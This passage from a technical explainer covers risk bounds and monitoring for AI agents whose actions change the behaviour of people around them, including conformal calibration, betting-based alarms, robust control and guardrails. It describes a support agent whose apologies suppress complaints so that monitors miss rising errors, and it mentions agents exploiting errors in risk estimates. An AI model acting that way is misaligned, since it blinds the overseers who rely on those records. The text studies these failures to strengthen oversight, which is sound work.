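The developer can't compute weights for the pedestrians' part of the change, because the old data contain no information about how pedestrians respond to a new policy. She could still use weights for her own agent's part and add an allowance for the pedestrians' part. If she can show that pedestrians' reactions shift the distribution of errors by at most 0.05 in total variation distance on either kind of street, the miss rate is at most 14% + 5% = 19%.

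### Detecting a rise in risk

When the developer cannot justify any such allowance, she can watch for failures after deployment, but repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, applied to fresh data every week, has a 64% chance of at least one in 20 weeks. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, avoid this buildup of false alarms with a confidence bound that holds at all times simultaneously.

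One monitoring test compares an upper limit on the risk before deployment, calculated from held-out data, with a lower limit on the risk since deployment, which the analyst updates whenever she learns new outcomes. She raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance. If the risk has not risen by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most $\delta$, however long the monitoring lasts.

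The tolerance lets the analyst ignore harmless shifts. In one experiment, a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits received distorted ones. Only moving the digits sideways or up and down consistently raised the error rate enough to trigger an alarm, although this looks like the mildest distortion to a person. But if the analyst resets the baseline to the current risk after every retraining, with a tolerance of half a percentage point, the risk can rise from 1% to 3% in four rounds without an alarm. A fixed limit on the risk, which Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow, avoids this.

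### How long an alarm takes

One way to build such a test is to place imaginary bets. Suppose the delivery robot should fall on at most 1% of its fast steps, and the analyst bets that the rate has risen to 3%. She starts with £1. Each fall multiplies her money by 3, and each step without a fall multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. If the rate is still 1%, she breaks even on average, so by the inequality behind the reach-avoid certificates she has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100. She can therefore use £100 as the alarm level.

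If the rate has risen to 3%, the logarithm of her money grows by about 0.013 per step on average. It has to reach $\ln 100\approx4.6$, which takes at least 350 steps on average. The same calculation for other failure rates, with the bets adjusted to match, gives these values:

| Failure rate after the change | Average steps before the alarm (at least) | Failures in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 4,200 | 63 |
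| 3% | 350 | 10 |
| 10% | 32 | 3 |

The smallest increase in risk causes the most failures before anyone notices it. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds the same general pattern, with an expected detection delay that varies inversely with the size of the increase.

The table assumes that the change happens as soon as monitoring starts. If the robot first takes 1,000 steps at the old rate, the analyst's £1 shrinks to about a hundredth of a penny, and she then needs roughly 1,050 steps to detect the change. She can avoid this by starting a new bet at every step and raising the alarm when any of them succeeds. With so many bets, false alarms are inevitable, and she can only limit how often they happen. With an alarm level of £20,000, false alarms are at least 20,000 steps apart on average, and she detects the rise to 3% within about 840 steps on average,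 whenever it happens.

The betting test is useful when the agent affects its surroundings because it does not require independent steps. It is enough that the chance of a fall is at most 1% at every step, whatever has happened before.

Researchers have looked for faster tests. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) keeps the limit on false alarms and aims to reduce the average time to detection. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) bet on the rank of each new prediction error among the calibration errors. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely and no betting strategy makes money on average, but if large errors become more common, bets on high ranks make money.

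A plain version of this test also raises alarms for harmless changes, such as when a hospital starts using a model on more young patients, whose outcomes are easier to predict. Prinster and colleagues therefore reweight the calibration errors to match the new mix of cases. An alarm then means that the weights are wrong or that the same kind of case now leads to different outcomes. A second test, which checks only the mix of cases, helps distinguish these causes. If it detects no change, the outcomes have probably changed, and a reaction to the agent can produce this pattern.

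They compared detection delays on three public datasets with an artificial change in outcomes, allowing a 1% chance of a false alarm. On medical spending data, their method took 116 cases on average to detect the change, while the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas took 537. On the other two datasets, the delays were 190 against 603 and 173 against 803. The comparison favours their rank-based method partly because all the changes were harmful, so the results don't show that a test based on ranks can also raise an alarm when predictions have become more accurate.

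Prinster and colleagues later corrected their main theorem. The sequence of ranks supports valid bets only if each new case depends on the set of past cases and not on their order. The hypothesis in their experiments satisfies this condition. A developer could not use the theorem to treat feedback as normal if it depends on when past events happened, as when staff are more careful in the week after an accident.

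### Adjusting the prediction set after every outcome

Instead of waiting for an alarm, a developer can adjust the size of the prediction set after every outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use a rule that takes one line:

$$
\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\eta\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).
$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ is the rate used to set the threshold at step $t$, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the rule adapts. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and enlarges the next set, while a success shrinks the next set slightly. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set includes every possible outcome, so a miss is impossible.

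This keeps $\alpha_t$ between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$. Adding up the rule over $T$ steps then shows that the average miss rate differs from the target by at most

$$
\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\eta}{T\eta}.
$$

The proof requires no assumptions about the data, so the result holds even if people react to the agent in hostile ways. With $\eta=0.005$ and a starting value of 0.1, the limit is about $181/T$, so it takes 18,100 steps to guarantee an average within one percentage point of the target. In tests on stock prices, Gibbs and Candès found that the rule kept coverage over two-year periods near 90%, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, where a fixed rate failed.

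The guarantee covers only the average miss rate over time. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as weaker than ordinary conformal coverage. Suppose a robot uses the rule with a 10% target, and the people around it move exactly as predicted for 1,800 steps. Every success raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005, so $\alpha_t$ reaches 1 and the circle around each pedestrian shrinks to almost nothing. If people then behave unpredictably, the circles can miss more than 200 times in a row before they grow to cover everything. The overall miss rate is still about 11%, close to the target.

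### Harm before the alarm

The betting test and the adaptive rule both respond only after failures. In the example with the £100 alarm level, four falls in a row would bring the analyst to only £81, so she needs at least five to reach it. Such monitors do not help when a single failure is unacceptable, as when an agent could delete the only copy of a company's records.

Delays in reporting make the problem worse. Suppose 1,000 robots each take one fast step a minute, so together they take 350 steps in about 20 seconds. If the analyst learns of each fall an hour later, the robots will have taken 60,000 more steps and fallen about 1,800 times by then. A developer can limit the falls by letting only a few robots use the new policy until the reports come in, but a small trial may not provoke the reaction she is trying to measure, as with the 100 walkers on the bridge.

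She could count near misses instead. If the robot used to skid 20 times for every fall, a rise in skids would appear long before a rise in falls. The ratio comes from the old policy, though, and a faster robot might fall on nearly every skid.

An alarm also requires a safe response. Guo and colleagues assume that the fallback policy meets the limit whenever the agent returns to it. For the delivery robot, slow driving may exceed the limit while pallets from the period of fast driving remain in the corridor. Only a fallback that is safe in every environment, such as switching the robot off, avoids this problem. Switching off may not be safe for agents whose work people depend on from minute to minute.

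### When the agent influences the monitoring data

All these monitors need the true outcomes. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow outcomes to arrive late or for only some cases, but the agent must not affect which failures get recorded. The customer-support agent breaks this condition when it offers apologies and small credits that discourage complaints.

Suppose an agent's error rate was 2% and customers complained about half of the errors, so 1% of conversations led to complaints. A new policy raises the error rate to 6%, but customers now complain about only a tenth of the errors, so the complaint rate falls to 0.6%. An analyst who bets on a rise in complaints will steadily lose money and never raise an alarm, although the error rate has tripled. The limit on false alarms still holds, because it applies only when the risk has not risen. None of these methods guarantees an alarm after a real increase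 in risk if the increase doesn't show up in the recorded data.

Random audits make errors show up in the record again. The company could randomly choose 1% of conversations after they end and have someone check each answer. The agent cannot know in advance which conversations will be chosen, so it cannot treat them differently. To detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 6% with the same 1% chance of a false alarm, the analyst needs at least 172 audits on average. Reaching 172 audits takes 17,200 conversations, in which the agent will have given about 1,000 wrong answers. Auditing 10% of conversations would reduce this to about 100 wrong answers, but auditing would cost ten times as much per conversation held.

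## Control when the surroundings react

Monitors and audits detect people's reactions only after those reactions have caused failures. That is too late for a car about to pass a pedestrian. The engineer has to allow for the pedestrian's reaction before she changes the car's plan, but the allowance she needs depends on the new plan.

### A safety radius that affects its own measurement

The engineer calculates the radius of the conformal circles around pedestrians from recorded prediction errors, but the radius also affects the errors. A smaller radius lets the robot pass closer to people, which makes them swerve and increases the prediction errors.

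Suppose that when the robot plans with a radius of $r$ metres, a circle needs a radius of

$$
T(r)=1.5-0.5\,r
$$

metres to contain 90% of the pedestrians' positions. If the robot starts with a radius of 2 metres, it stays far away, people walk almost straight, and a circle of 0.5 metres would be enough. An engineer who therefore sets the radius to 0.5 metres will find that 90% coverage now takes 1.25 metres. Further recalibration gives 1.25, 0.88, 1.06 and 0.97 metres, approaching 1 metre, the only radius that fits the behaviour it causes. Until then, the circle is too small in every second round.

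### Adding a margin for each change of plan

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) prevents these gaps in coverage by adding a margin whenever the plan changes. In this method, a car repeats the same kind of drive, and its policy is a plan that fixes every control input before the drive begins. The engineer starts with a radius $r_0$ large enough to be safe for the first plan, much as *Performative Risk Control* starts from a threshold known to cause no loss.

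The car then makes, say, 1,000 drives with that plan. For each drive, the engineer records the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions at any moment. She sets the new radius, $q_0$, to the 939th smallest of these errors, which gives her 95% confidence that it covers at least 90% of later walks under the same plan. Ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target would use the 901st smallest.

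A new plan changes how pedestrians walk, so $q_0$ may be too small for it. Imagine the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, meeting the car under the old plan $\pi_j$ and under the new plan $\pi_{j+1}$. Suppose that the pedestrian's two paths never differ by more than a constant $\beta$ times the largest change in the car's inputs, written $\lVert\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\rVert$. The prediction error then grows by at most the same amount, so a safe radius for the new plan is any $r_{j+1}$ with

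$$
r_{j+1}\ \ge\ q_j+\beta\,\lVert \pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\rVert .
$$

In Mahrous and Di Pietro's coverage transfer theorem, a shift in the distribution lowered the coverage. Here the engineer widens the circle to keep the coverage at 90% despite the shift.

The car's planner needs the new radius to produce the new plan, so $r_{j+1}$ affects both sides of the inequality. A computer can search for the smallest radius that satisfies it by making a plan for each candidate. A quicker method assumes that the plan changes by at most $L_U$ when the radius changes by one metre. With $\kappa=\beta L_U$, the margin is at most $\kappa|r_{j+1}-r_j|$, and for $\kappa<1$ the smallest safe radius is

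$$
r_{j+1}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q_j\le r_j,\\[2ex] \dfrac{q_j-\kappa r_j}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q_j>r_j.\end{cases}
$$

In the earlier example, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Starting from 2 metres with a measured radius of 0.5, the formula gives (0.5 + 0.5 × 2)/1.5 = 1 metre, which is what the new plan needs. The match is exact because these pedestrians react as strongly as $\kappa$ allows. If they hardly reacted and a circle of 0.5 metres were always enough, the radius would go from 2 metres to 1, 0.67 and 0.56, so the engineer's caution would keep the circle wider than necessary for a few rounds.

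### What the margin assumes

The safety guarantee covers each new plan before the car uses it, whether or not the radius settles. The convergence guarantee needs a stronger condition. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the distance to the stable radius by at most $2\kappa/(1-\kappa)$, apart from sampling error. This factor is below 1 only if $\kappa<1/3$.

The strict condition comes from rounds in which the radius has to grow. Increasing the radius changes the plan, and that change requires more margin, so the radius can overshoot. In rounds where the radius shrinks, the factor is $2\kappa/(1+\kappa)$, which is below 1 for every $\kappa$ below 1. If the engineer could measure $q_j$ without sampling error, a radius that started above the stable value would only shrink towards it.

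A usable value of $\beta$ is hard to obtain. The researchers derive a formula for it from the equations of motion, but its value grows exponentially with the length of the drive. For their car simulation, which has 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, the formula gives a $\beta$ of about 190 even if the car and the pedestrian always stay at least 0.8 metres apart. Changing the car's planned velocity by 0.01 metres per second would then require almost 2 metres of extra margin.

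They suggest estimating $\beta$ instead, by comparing plans for many radii and taking the steepest change in the pedestrian's path. This slightly lowers the statistical confidence. It also requires testing small radii that may be unsafe, which an engineer can do without danger only in a simulator. The bound then depends on whether real pedestrians react like simulated ones.

For some reactions, no finite $\beta$ exists. For example, a pedestrian might step off the kerb only if the car slows below a certain speed, so a tiny change in the car's plan can move the pedestrian by a metre or more.

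The 95% confidence also applies to each round separately. Each radius has up to a 5% chance of being invalid, and over 20 rounds these chances could add up to 100%, so the engineer has no assurance that all 20 radii are valid. She can get 95% confidence in all 20 together by allowing only a 0.25% chance per round. This is a small adjustment, since with 1,000 drives per round she would take the 955th smallest error instead of the 939th.

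Finally, the larger radius may rule out every plan. Suppose a robot must stay 0.8 metres plus the radius away from the predicted position of a pedestrian in the middle of a corridor 3 metres wide. Once the radius exceeds 0.7 metres, the robot cannot pass, even if it has no width of its own.

### Simulated cars and drones

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car and a pedestrian who moves away more strongly as the car gets closer. The predictor ignores this reaction. With the margin, the radius fell from its large starting value to about 0.78 metres, the car's path became more efficient, and coverage stayed at the 90% target.

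When the researchers recalibrated after every round but left out the margin, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered once the radius had settled. With a fixed radius of about 0.54 metres, calibrated once, coverage was close to zero. Low coverage means that the pedestrian was often outside the circle, which does not necessarily imply a danger of collision, because the simulated pedestrian always retreats from the car.

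In the other test, a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, flew among five others. The radius shrank from 8 metres to 3.82 metres after one round and to about 1 metre after five. The drone made better progress towards its goal, and coverage stayed above 90%. The researchers set $\kappa$ to 0.6, so their convergence theorem does not apply. But the radius mostly had to shrink, and the factor for shrinking rounds is 0.75.

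No drone collided under any method, including those without a margin. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions by training with drones like themselves, and they reacted little when the first drone's plan changed. The experiment shows that the method can reduce an unnecessarily large radius without losing coverage, but it does not test whether the margin prevents crashes.

### A guarantee that holds only at the end

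Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, use repeated calibration without a margin. Their agent starts with a radius of zero, so it trusts its predictions completely. After each round of trials, they calculate a new radius $\hat q$ from the prediction errors and move most of the way towards it:

$$
q_{\text{new}}=(1-\gamma)\,q_{\text{old}}+\gamma\,\hat q ,
$$

with $\gamma$ between 0.8 and 0.9 in the main experiments. They stop when the radius hardly changes. The guarantee applies only to the radius at which the process settles, which is performatively stable.

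The convergence theorem requires $L_{\text{MPC}}\cdot L_{\text{CP}}<1$. $L_{\text{MPC}}$ limits how far the distribution of paths moves, in Wasserstein distance, when the radius changes by one unit. $L_{\text{CP}}$ limits how far the measured radius moves when the distribution changes by one unit, and it is at most 1 under mild conditions. In the pedestrian example, changing the radius by one metre moves the measured radius by 0.5 metres, so repeated calibration converges.

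Moving only part of the way to the recalibrated radius can help when the reaction is too strong for the theorem. Suppose $T(r)=2.5-1.5\,r$, which has a stable radius of 1 metre. Starting from 1.1 metres, full recalibration gives 0.85, 1.23 and 0.66, each further from 1 than the last. With $\gamma=0.5$, the radius moves halfway each time, going from 1.1 to 0.98 and then to 1.01.

Binny and Dixit tested the method in simulations where two or three vehicles cross paths. A run succeeds if the first vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collide. The table also gives the share of positions that fell outside the predicted regions. This share was supposed to be at most 15% with two vehicles and 10% with three.

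| Method | Success, two vehicles | Positions missed | Success, three vehicles | Positions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No radius | 57.0% | – | 24.5% | – |
| One calibration | 90.5% | 0.3% | 88.5% | 40.4% |
| Repeated calibration | 96.5% | 12.4% | 87.5% | 11.0% |
| Repeated calibration, retrained predictor | 97.0% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% |

The largest improvement over a single calibration is 8.5 percentage points, from 88.5% to 97.0%. The researchers report it as 9.6%, which is the relative increase. This improvement required retraining the predictor in every round. With three vehicles, repeated calibration alone did slightly worse than a single calibration.

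A single calibration made the regions far too large in the two-vehicle experiment, and some runs ended in deadlock. In the three-vehicle experiment, where all the vehicles now used the method, the regions were too small and missed four times as many positions as allowed. An engineer who knows only that other agents will react cannot tell whether the old radius will be too large or too small.

The three-vehicle case also shows that a small last step does not prove the process has settled. Without retraining, the radii met the stopping rule after four rounds, but they began to swing again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds. The swings were larger when $\gamma$ was larger, as in the calculation above.

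The early rounds are dangerous because they have no protection. With two vehicles, 42.5% of the runs in the starting round ended in a collision. After the second recalibration, 6.5% still did, and the regions missed 16.6% of positions, which is above the limit. These collisions were harmless in a simulator, but on a street the engineer would need the safe first radius and the margins of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues.

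### A game against the distribution

Both methods need many rounds of trials. An engineer who cannot run them can instead choose an ambiguity set and require the bound to hold for every distribution in it. *A Dynamic Game Approach to Distributionally Robust Safety Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Yang, 2017) treats this as a game. The controller chooses actions to maximise the probability of staying safe, and an imaginary opponent chooses distributions from the set to minimise it.

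Yang's results cover systems that only have to stay safe. Chen and colleagues extend the game to reach-avoid tasks, using their ambiguity set of all distributions within a Wasserstein distance $\theta$ of a nominal one. Let $f(x,a,w)$ be the next state when the controller takes action $a$ in state $x$ and the disturbance is $w$, and let $\mathbb{D}$ be the ambiguity set. The backward calculation changes only for states that are safe but not yet in the target, where it becomes

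$$
v_t(x)=\max_{a}\ \inf_{\mu\in\mathbb{D}}\int v_{t+1}\big(f(x,a,w)\big)\,\mu(dw).
$$

The infimum represents the choice of an opponent who knows the state and the action before choosing a distribution, and who may choose a different one at every step.

The bound can still hold when people react to a policy. If their reactions produce a new distribution at each step, and these distributions all lie in the set, then the opponent could have chosen the same ones. The opponent's best strategy is at least as harmful, so the actual probability of success is at least the calculated one. The engineer only has to know that the resulting distributions will stay inside the set, not how people will react.

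The delivery robot gives a simple case. Let the ambiguity set contain every row of probabilities within a total variation distance of 0.02 of the original table. When the robot drives fast, the opponent's best move is to take two percentage points from arriving at the dock and add them to falling down the stairs. Over three steps, this gives:

| Surroundings | Reaches the dock | Falls |
|---|---|---|
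| Original table | 92.5% | 1.5% |
| Staff leave pallets in the corridor | 90.4% | 4.5% |
| Worst case in the set | 89.4% | 4.6% |

The pallets shift two percentage points of probability from staying in the corridor to falling. This change is inside the set, so the bounds hold. If the pallets had raised the risk of falling at each step to 6% instead of 3%, the change would have been outside the set, and the bound of 4.6% would have been false.

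Yang builds the ambiguity set from estimates of the disturbance's average and spread. The set contains every distribution whose average is within a chosen distance of the estimated average and whose spread is at most a chosen multiple of the estimated spread. In a simulated test, a cooling unit had to keep a temperature between 19 and 22 degrees for 90 minutes with a probability of at least 95%. A controller designed for an assumed distribution with half the true variance left the range in 1,365 of 10,000 runs, so it stayed safe only 86% of the time. The controller designed for the whole set left the range in 5 runs. It was much safer than required because the true distribution was far from the worst one in the set.

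The error in that test was a wrong estimate of a fixed distribution. Chen and colleagues describe using the same mathematics to protect against either an opponent who changes the distribution or an unknown distribution that stays the same. For the second purpose, an engineer can choose $\theta$ from the number of records she has, since more data give a better estimate. That $\theta$ is too small when people react, because it allows only for errors in estimating the old distribution. She also needs to allow for how far their behaviour may change.

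For tasks that only require staying safe, Chen and colleagues also avoid the full recursion by using barrier certificates whose condition must hold for the worst distribution in the set.

### Sets whose size depends on the decision

Yang's game and that of Chen and colleagues use the same ambiguity set for every action. When people react to some policies but not others, this overstates the risk of the policies they don't react to. Suppose the engineer also applies the set of radius 0.02 to slow driving, although staff leave pallets only when the robot drives fast. The worst-case fall rate of slow driving rises from 0.1% to 2.1% per step. Over three steps it reaches 4.6%, the same as for fast driving, so the calculation no longer shows that slow driving is safer.

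A decision-dependent ambiguity set has a size that varies with the choice. If the set for slow driving has radius 0, the bound on falls is 0.2% for slow driving and 4.6% for fast driving. When the set depends only on the current state and action, the engineer can put $\mathbb{D}(x,a)$ in place of $\mathbb{D}$ and run the backward calculation as before. In general, she might use

$$
\text{radius}=\theta_0+L\cdot(\text{distance from the old policy}),
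$$

where $\theta_0$ allows for limited data and $L$ is the sensitivity of the surroundings. The circles of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues work in the same way, with $q_j$ as the part learned from data and $\beta$ as the sensitivity.

The calculation is harder if staff react to how often the robot drives fast, because the set then depends on the whole policy. One solution is to consider only policies that drive fast with probability at most $s$ in any state, and to give all of them a set large enough to cover the staff's reaction to $s$. The engineer runs the calculation for several values of $s$ and keeps the best result that meets her limit on falls.

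If the radius is $0.02\,s$ and the robot drives fast as often as the limit allows, the guarantees over three steps are:

| Limit on fast driving | Guaranteed chance of reaching the dock | Bound on falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 69% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 81% | 2.9% |
| 100% | 89% | 4.6% |

With a 1% limit on falls, the robot could drive fast a little over a tenth of the time. This fraction depends on the factor 0.02, which the engineer has to justify.

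### How small shifts add up

The opponent can shift the distribution again at every step, so the harm grows with the length of the task. An agent with a 0.1% chance of failure per step has a 9.5% chance of failing within 100 steps. If people's reaction raises the failure rate to 0.3% per step, the risk over 100 steps becomes $1-0.997^{100}$, or 26%.

A general limit follows from replacing the old transition kernel with the new one, one step at a time. Suppose the two kernels differ by a total variation distance of at most $\rho$ in every state. By the total variation inequality, each replacement changes the probability of failure by at most $\rho$. After $T$ replacements,

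$$
P_{\text{new}}(F)\le P_{\text{old}}(F)+T\rho .
$$

With $\rho=0.2\%$, the limit is 9.5% + 100 × 0.2% = 29.5%. The actual figure of 26% is lower because the sum counts some failures twice. The general limit also covers shifts that raise the risk indirectly, by taking the agent to a state where failure is more likely.

Now suppose the developer changes a share of the agent's choices, and the surroundings react by shifting at each step by at most 0.02 times that share. Suppose also that the new choices would be no riskier than the old ones if the surroundings did not react.

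| Share of choices changed | Shift per step | Worst-case risk over 100 steps | General limit | Steps with a risk below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 51 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 26% | 29.5% | 17 |
| 50% | 1% | 67% | above 100% | 4 |
| 100% | 2% | 88% | above 100% | 2 |

The general limit reaches 100%, and so gives no information, once the shift is about 0.9% per step. The exact worst case is still below 100%, but a bound of 67% is too high to show that the agent is safe. For a task of 1,000 steps, the general limit reaches 100% at a shift of less than 0.04% per step, because the old risk alone is already 63%.

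Ambiguity sets based on Wasserstein distance can become useless just as quickly. Suppose a cooling unit can return a room to 21 degrees before every step, the limit is 22 degrees, and the recorded disturbances are all zero. With a radius of $\theta=0.05$ degrees, the opponent can move 5% of the probability by one degree, which gives the room a 5% chance of being too hot at each step. Over 18 steps, the risk bound is 60%. To keep the bound below 5%, $\theta$ would have to be below 0.003 degrees, which is probably smaller than the thermometer's error.

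At a radius of 1 degree, the opponent can make the room too hot at every step, and the guaranteed probability of safety is zero. Chen and colleagues describe how, in general, the guarantee falls from the average over the nominal distribution to the result of the worst single disturbance as $\theta$ grows. If some possible disturbance causes a failure whatever the controller does, the guarantee is zero once the set is large enough.

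The engineer can improve the bound by finding out which steps involve people who might react. Suppose only 10 of the agent's 100 steps involve people who might change their behaviour, and the other 90 use software that behaves the same way for every policy. A shift of 0.2% in those 10 steps raises the worst-case risk from 9.5% to 11.3% instead of 26%. She needs evidence that the other 90 steps are unaffected, including evidence that the 10 steps don't change the states in which the agent takes the other 90.

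## Risk bounds for open-ended AI agents

An engineer can identify the steps at which people might react only if she knows what the agent will do. Nobody fixes an open-ended agent's tasks and actions in advance. In one day it might write software, negotiate a contract and trade shares, while thousands of copies do the same for other customers. Two research programmes have nevertheless tried to work out how to give such a system a quantified limit on harm.

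### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of high-risk AI should have to show a quantified safety guarantee, and they doubt that tests alone can provide one. For example, a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in may fail more often once other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

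Their proposal has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that calculates or bounds the probability that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

Dalrymple and colleagues add the demanding condition that the world model should cover every potential future effect of the system and its environment that is relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should over-approximate these effects by including more outcomes than can really occur, so that a system that is safe in the model is also safe in reality. A bound that met this condition would still hold after deployment, because the model would already include people's reactions. The condition rules out assuming a fixed distribution, and Dalrymple and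 colleagues say developers should expect the distribution to shift, since powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

Dalrymple and colleagues formally define the world model as taking a state and an action and returning a set of probability distributions for what happens next. The policy is not an input, so an engineer has to represent people's reactions to it either in the state, as habits and expectations, or in the set, as with the ambiguity sets of control theory. For human behaviour, they suggest using the set. The model would list a range of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would check the specification against all of them. They accept that engineers cannot model social phenomena as rigorously as sensors.

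They also show how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that is safe for $n$ steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon=0.1\%$, this bound falls to about 0.005% after 10,000 steps, or a little over a day for an agent that acts every ten seconds.

The value of $\epsilon$ also has to hold for the policy the developer deploys. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that learn to predict the results of actions, points out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. An error rate measured on randomly chosen actions may therefore be lower than the error rate on the actions a planner selects.

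### Bounding harm with a Bayesian oracle

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies what a verifier can do when nobody knows which world model is true. The paper considers a set of theories that all fit the data, one of which is correct. If the verifier uses the highest probability of harm that any of these theories gives, it never underestimates the true probability.

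The method also accounts for how plausible each theory is, starting from a prior probability and updating it by Bayes' rule as data come in. A theory here describes what produces all the observations, including how the agent chooses its actions. Before each action, a guardrail program calculates a cautious probability of harm and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a chosen limit.

The simpler of the two theorems requires independent observations from one fixed distribution. After enough data, the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm gives an upper limit on the true harm. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed. It also doesn't apply to most agents, because their actions affect what they observe next.

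The other theorem allows each observation to depend on everything that happened before, so it can cover people who react to the agent. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. (Here $\alpha$ is a cutoff for plausibility and not a miss rate.) Write $I^\alpha$ for the theories it keeps, $\tau^*$ for the true theory, $H$ for harm and $x$ for the action and its circumstances. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step,

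$$
P(H\mid \text{data},x,\tau^*)\ \le\ \max_{\tau\in I^\alpha}P(H\mid \text{data},x,\tau).
$$

The proof resembles the argument for the betting test. The inverse of the true theory's probability never rises on average, so the chance that this probability ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior value is at most $\delta$. If it never falls that low, the true theory passes the cutoff.

Suppose the delivery robot has always driven slowly, and an analyst has three theories about what the warehouse staff will do if it starts to drive fast:

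| Theory | Probability | Risk of a fall per fast step |
|---|---|---|
| Staff do not react | 70% | 1% |
| Staff leave pallets in the corridor | 25% | 3% |
| Staff push loaded trolleys through the corridor | 5% | 20% |

All three theories give the same predictions for slow driving, so months of slow driving leave their probabilities unchanged. The guardrail drops the trolley theory and uses a risk of 3% when $\alpha=0.1$, but keeps the theory and uses 20% when $\alpha=0.02$. For 95% confidence whichever theory is true, $\alpha$ must be below 0.05 × 5% = 0.0025, so the guardrail has to use 20%.

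The method can therefore allow for a reaction that has never happened, but only if one of the theories describes it. If the staff do something that no theory in the table describes, the theorem gives no guarantee. Adding theories makes this less likely but makes the guardrail more cautious. If the true theory is one of a million equally likely ones, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00000005. The guardrail would then keep almost every theory that the data have not contradicted, and for most actions at least one of these would probably predict harm.

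Bengio and colleagues tested this trade-off in a simulated game. In each round an agent chose one of ten actions and received a random reward, and the game ended in an explosion if the reward was too high. There were 1,024 possible rules for how the rewards depended on the actions. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a very small $\alpha$ rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and the agent often died. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk when $\alpha$ was large. The true rule was always among the 1,024, and the agent's choices didn't change it, so the game didn't test how the method performs when the true theory is missing or when people react to the agent.

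They also describe a problem with recorded data. One theory might predict actual harm and another recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, both fit equally well and keep their relative probabilities. If recording fails, as when the support agent's apologies discourage complaints, the data favour the second theory, which is the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the system could treat interference with the records as a harm in itself and try to avoid the first instance. This works only while $\alpha$ is small enough for the guardrail to keep the right theory. The open problems they list include calculating the probabilities for realistic sets of theories and making sure that the agent has not learned to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

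### Both programmes in 2026

Dalrymple launched a programme called Safeguarded AI at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It hoped for quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

ARIA has changed its plan for the Safeguarded AI programme. Ammann, the programme's current director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised thesis from May 2026, that AI has advanced faster than the programme expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes, according to the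 programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where it funds eight projects. It has a budget of £59 million and ends in late 2027.

ARIA's new focus suits formal proof better, although ARIA does not say it made the change because world models of society proved impossible. A proof that a program meets its specification can cover every possible input, including inputs from an attacker who has studied the program. Ammann mentions seL4, a formally verified operating-system core, as one of the components that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. She suggests that for scientific models, such as those of epidemics and national economies, verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model can still be wrong about how people will react.

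Bengio now leads research at LawZero, a nonprofit. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces a mathematical safety case for a system that makes honest predictions and has no goals of its own. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same research, Bengio argued that such a predictor might withhold knowledge but would not lie, and that it is unlikely to acquire goals by accident.

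Honesty would remove one reason for a system to change its surroundings, but people would still act on its predictions. The hospital's cancer model had no goals, and it became accurate again after retraining while more patients died. A guardrail built on an honest predictor would need to include the effects of the predictor's own forecasts when estimating harm.

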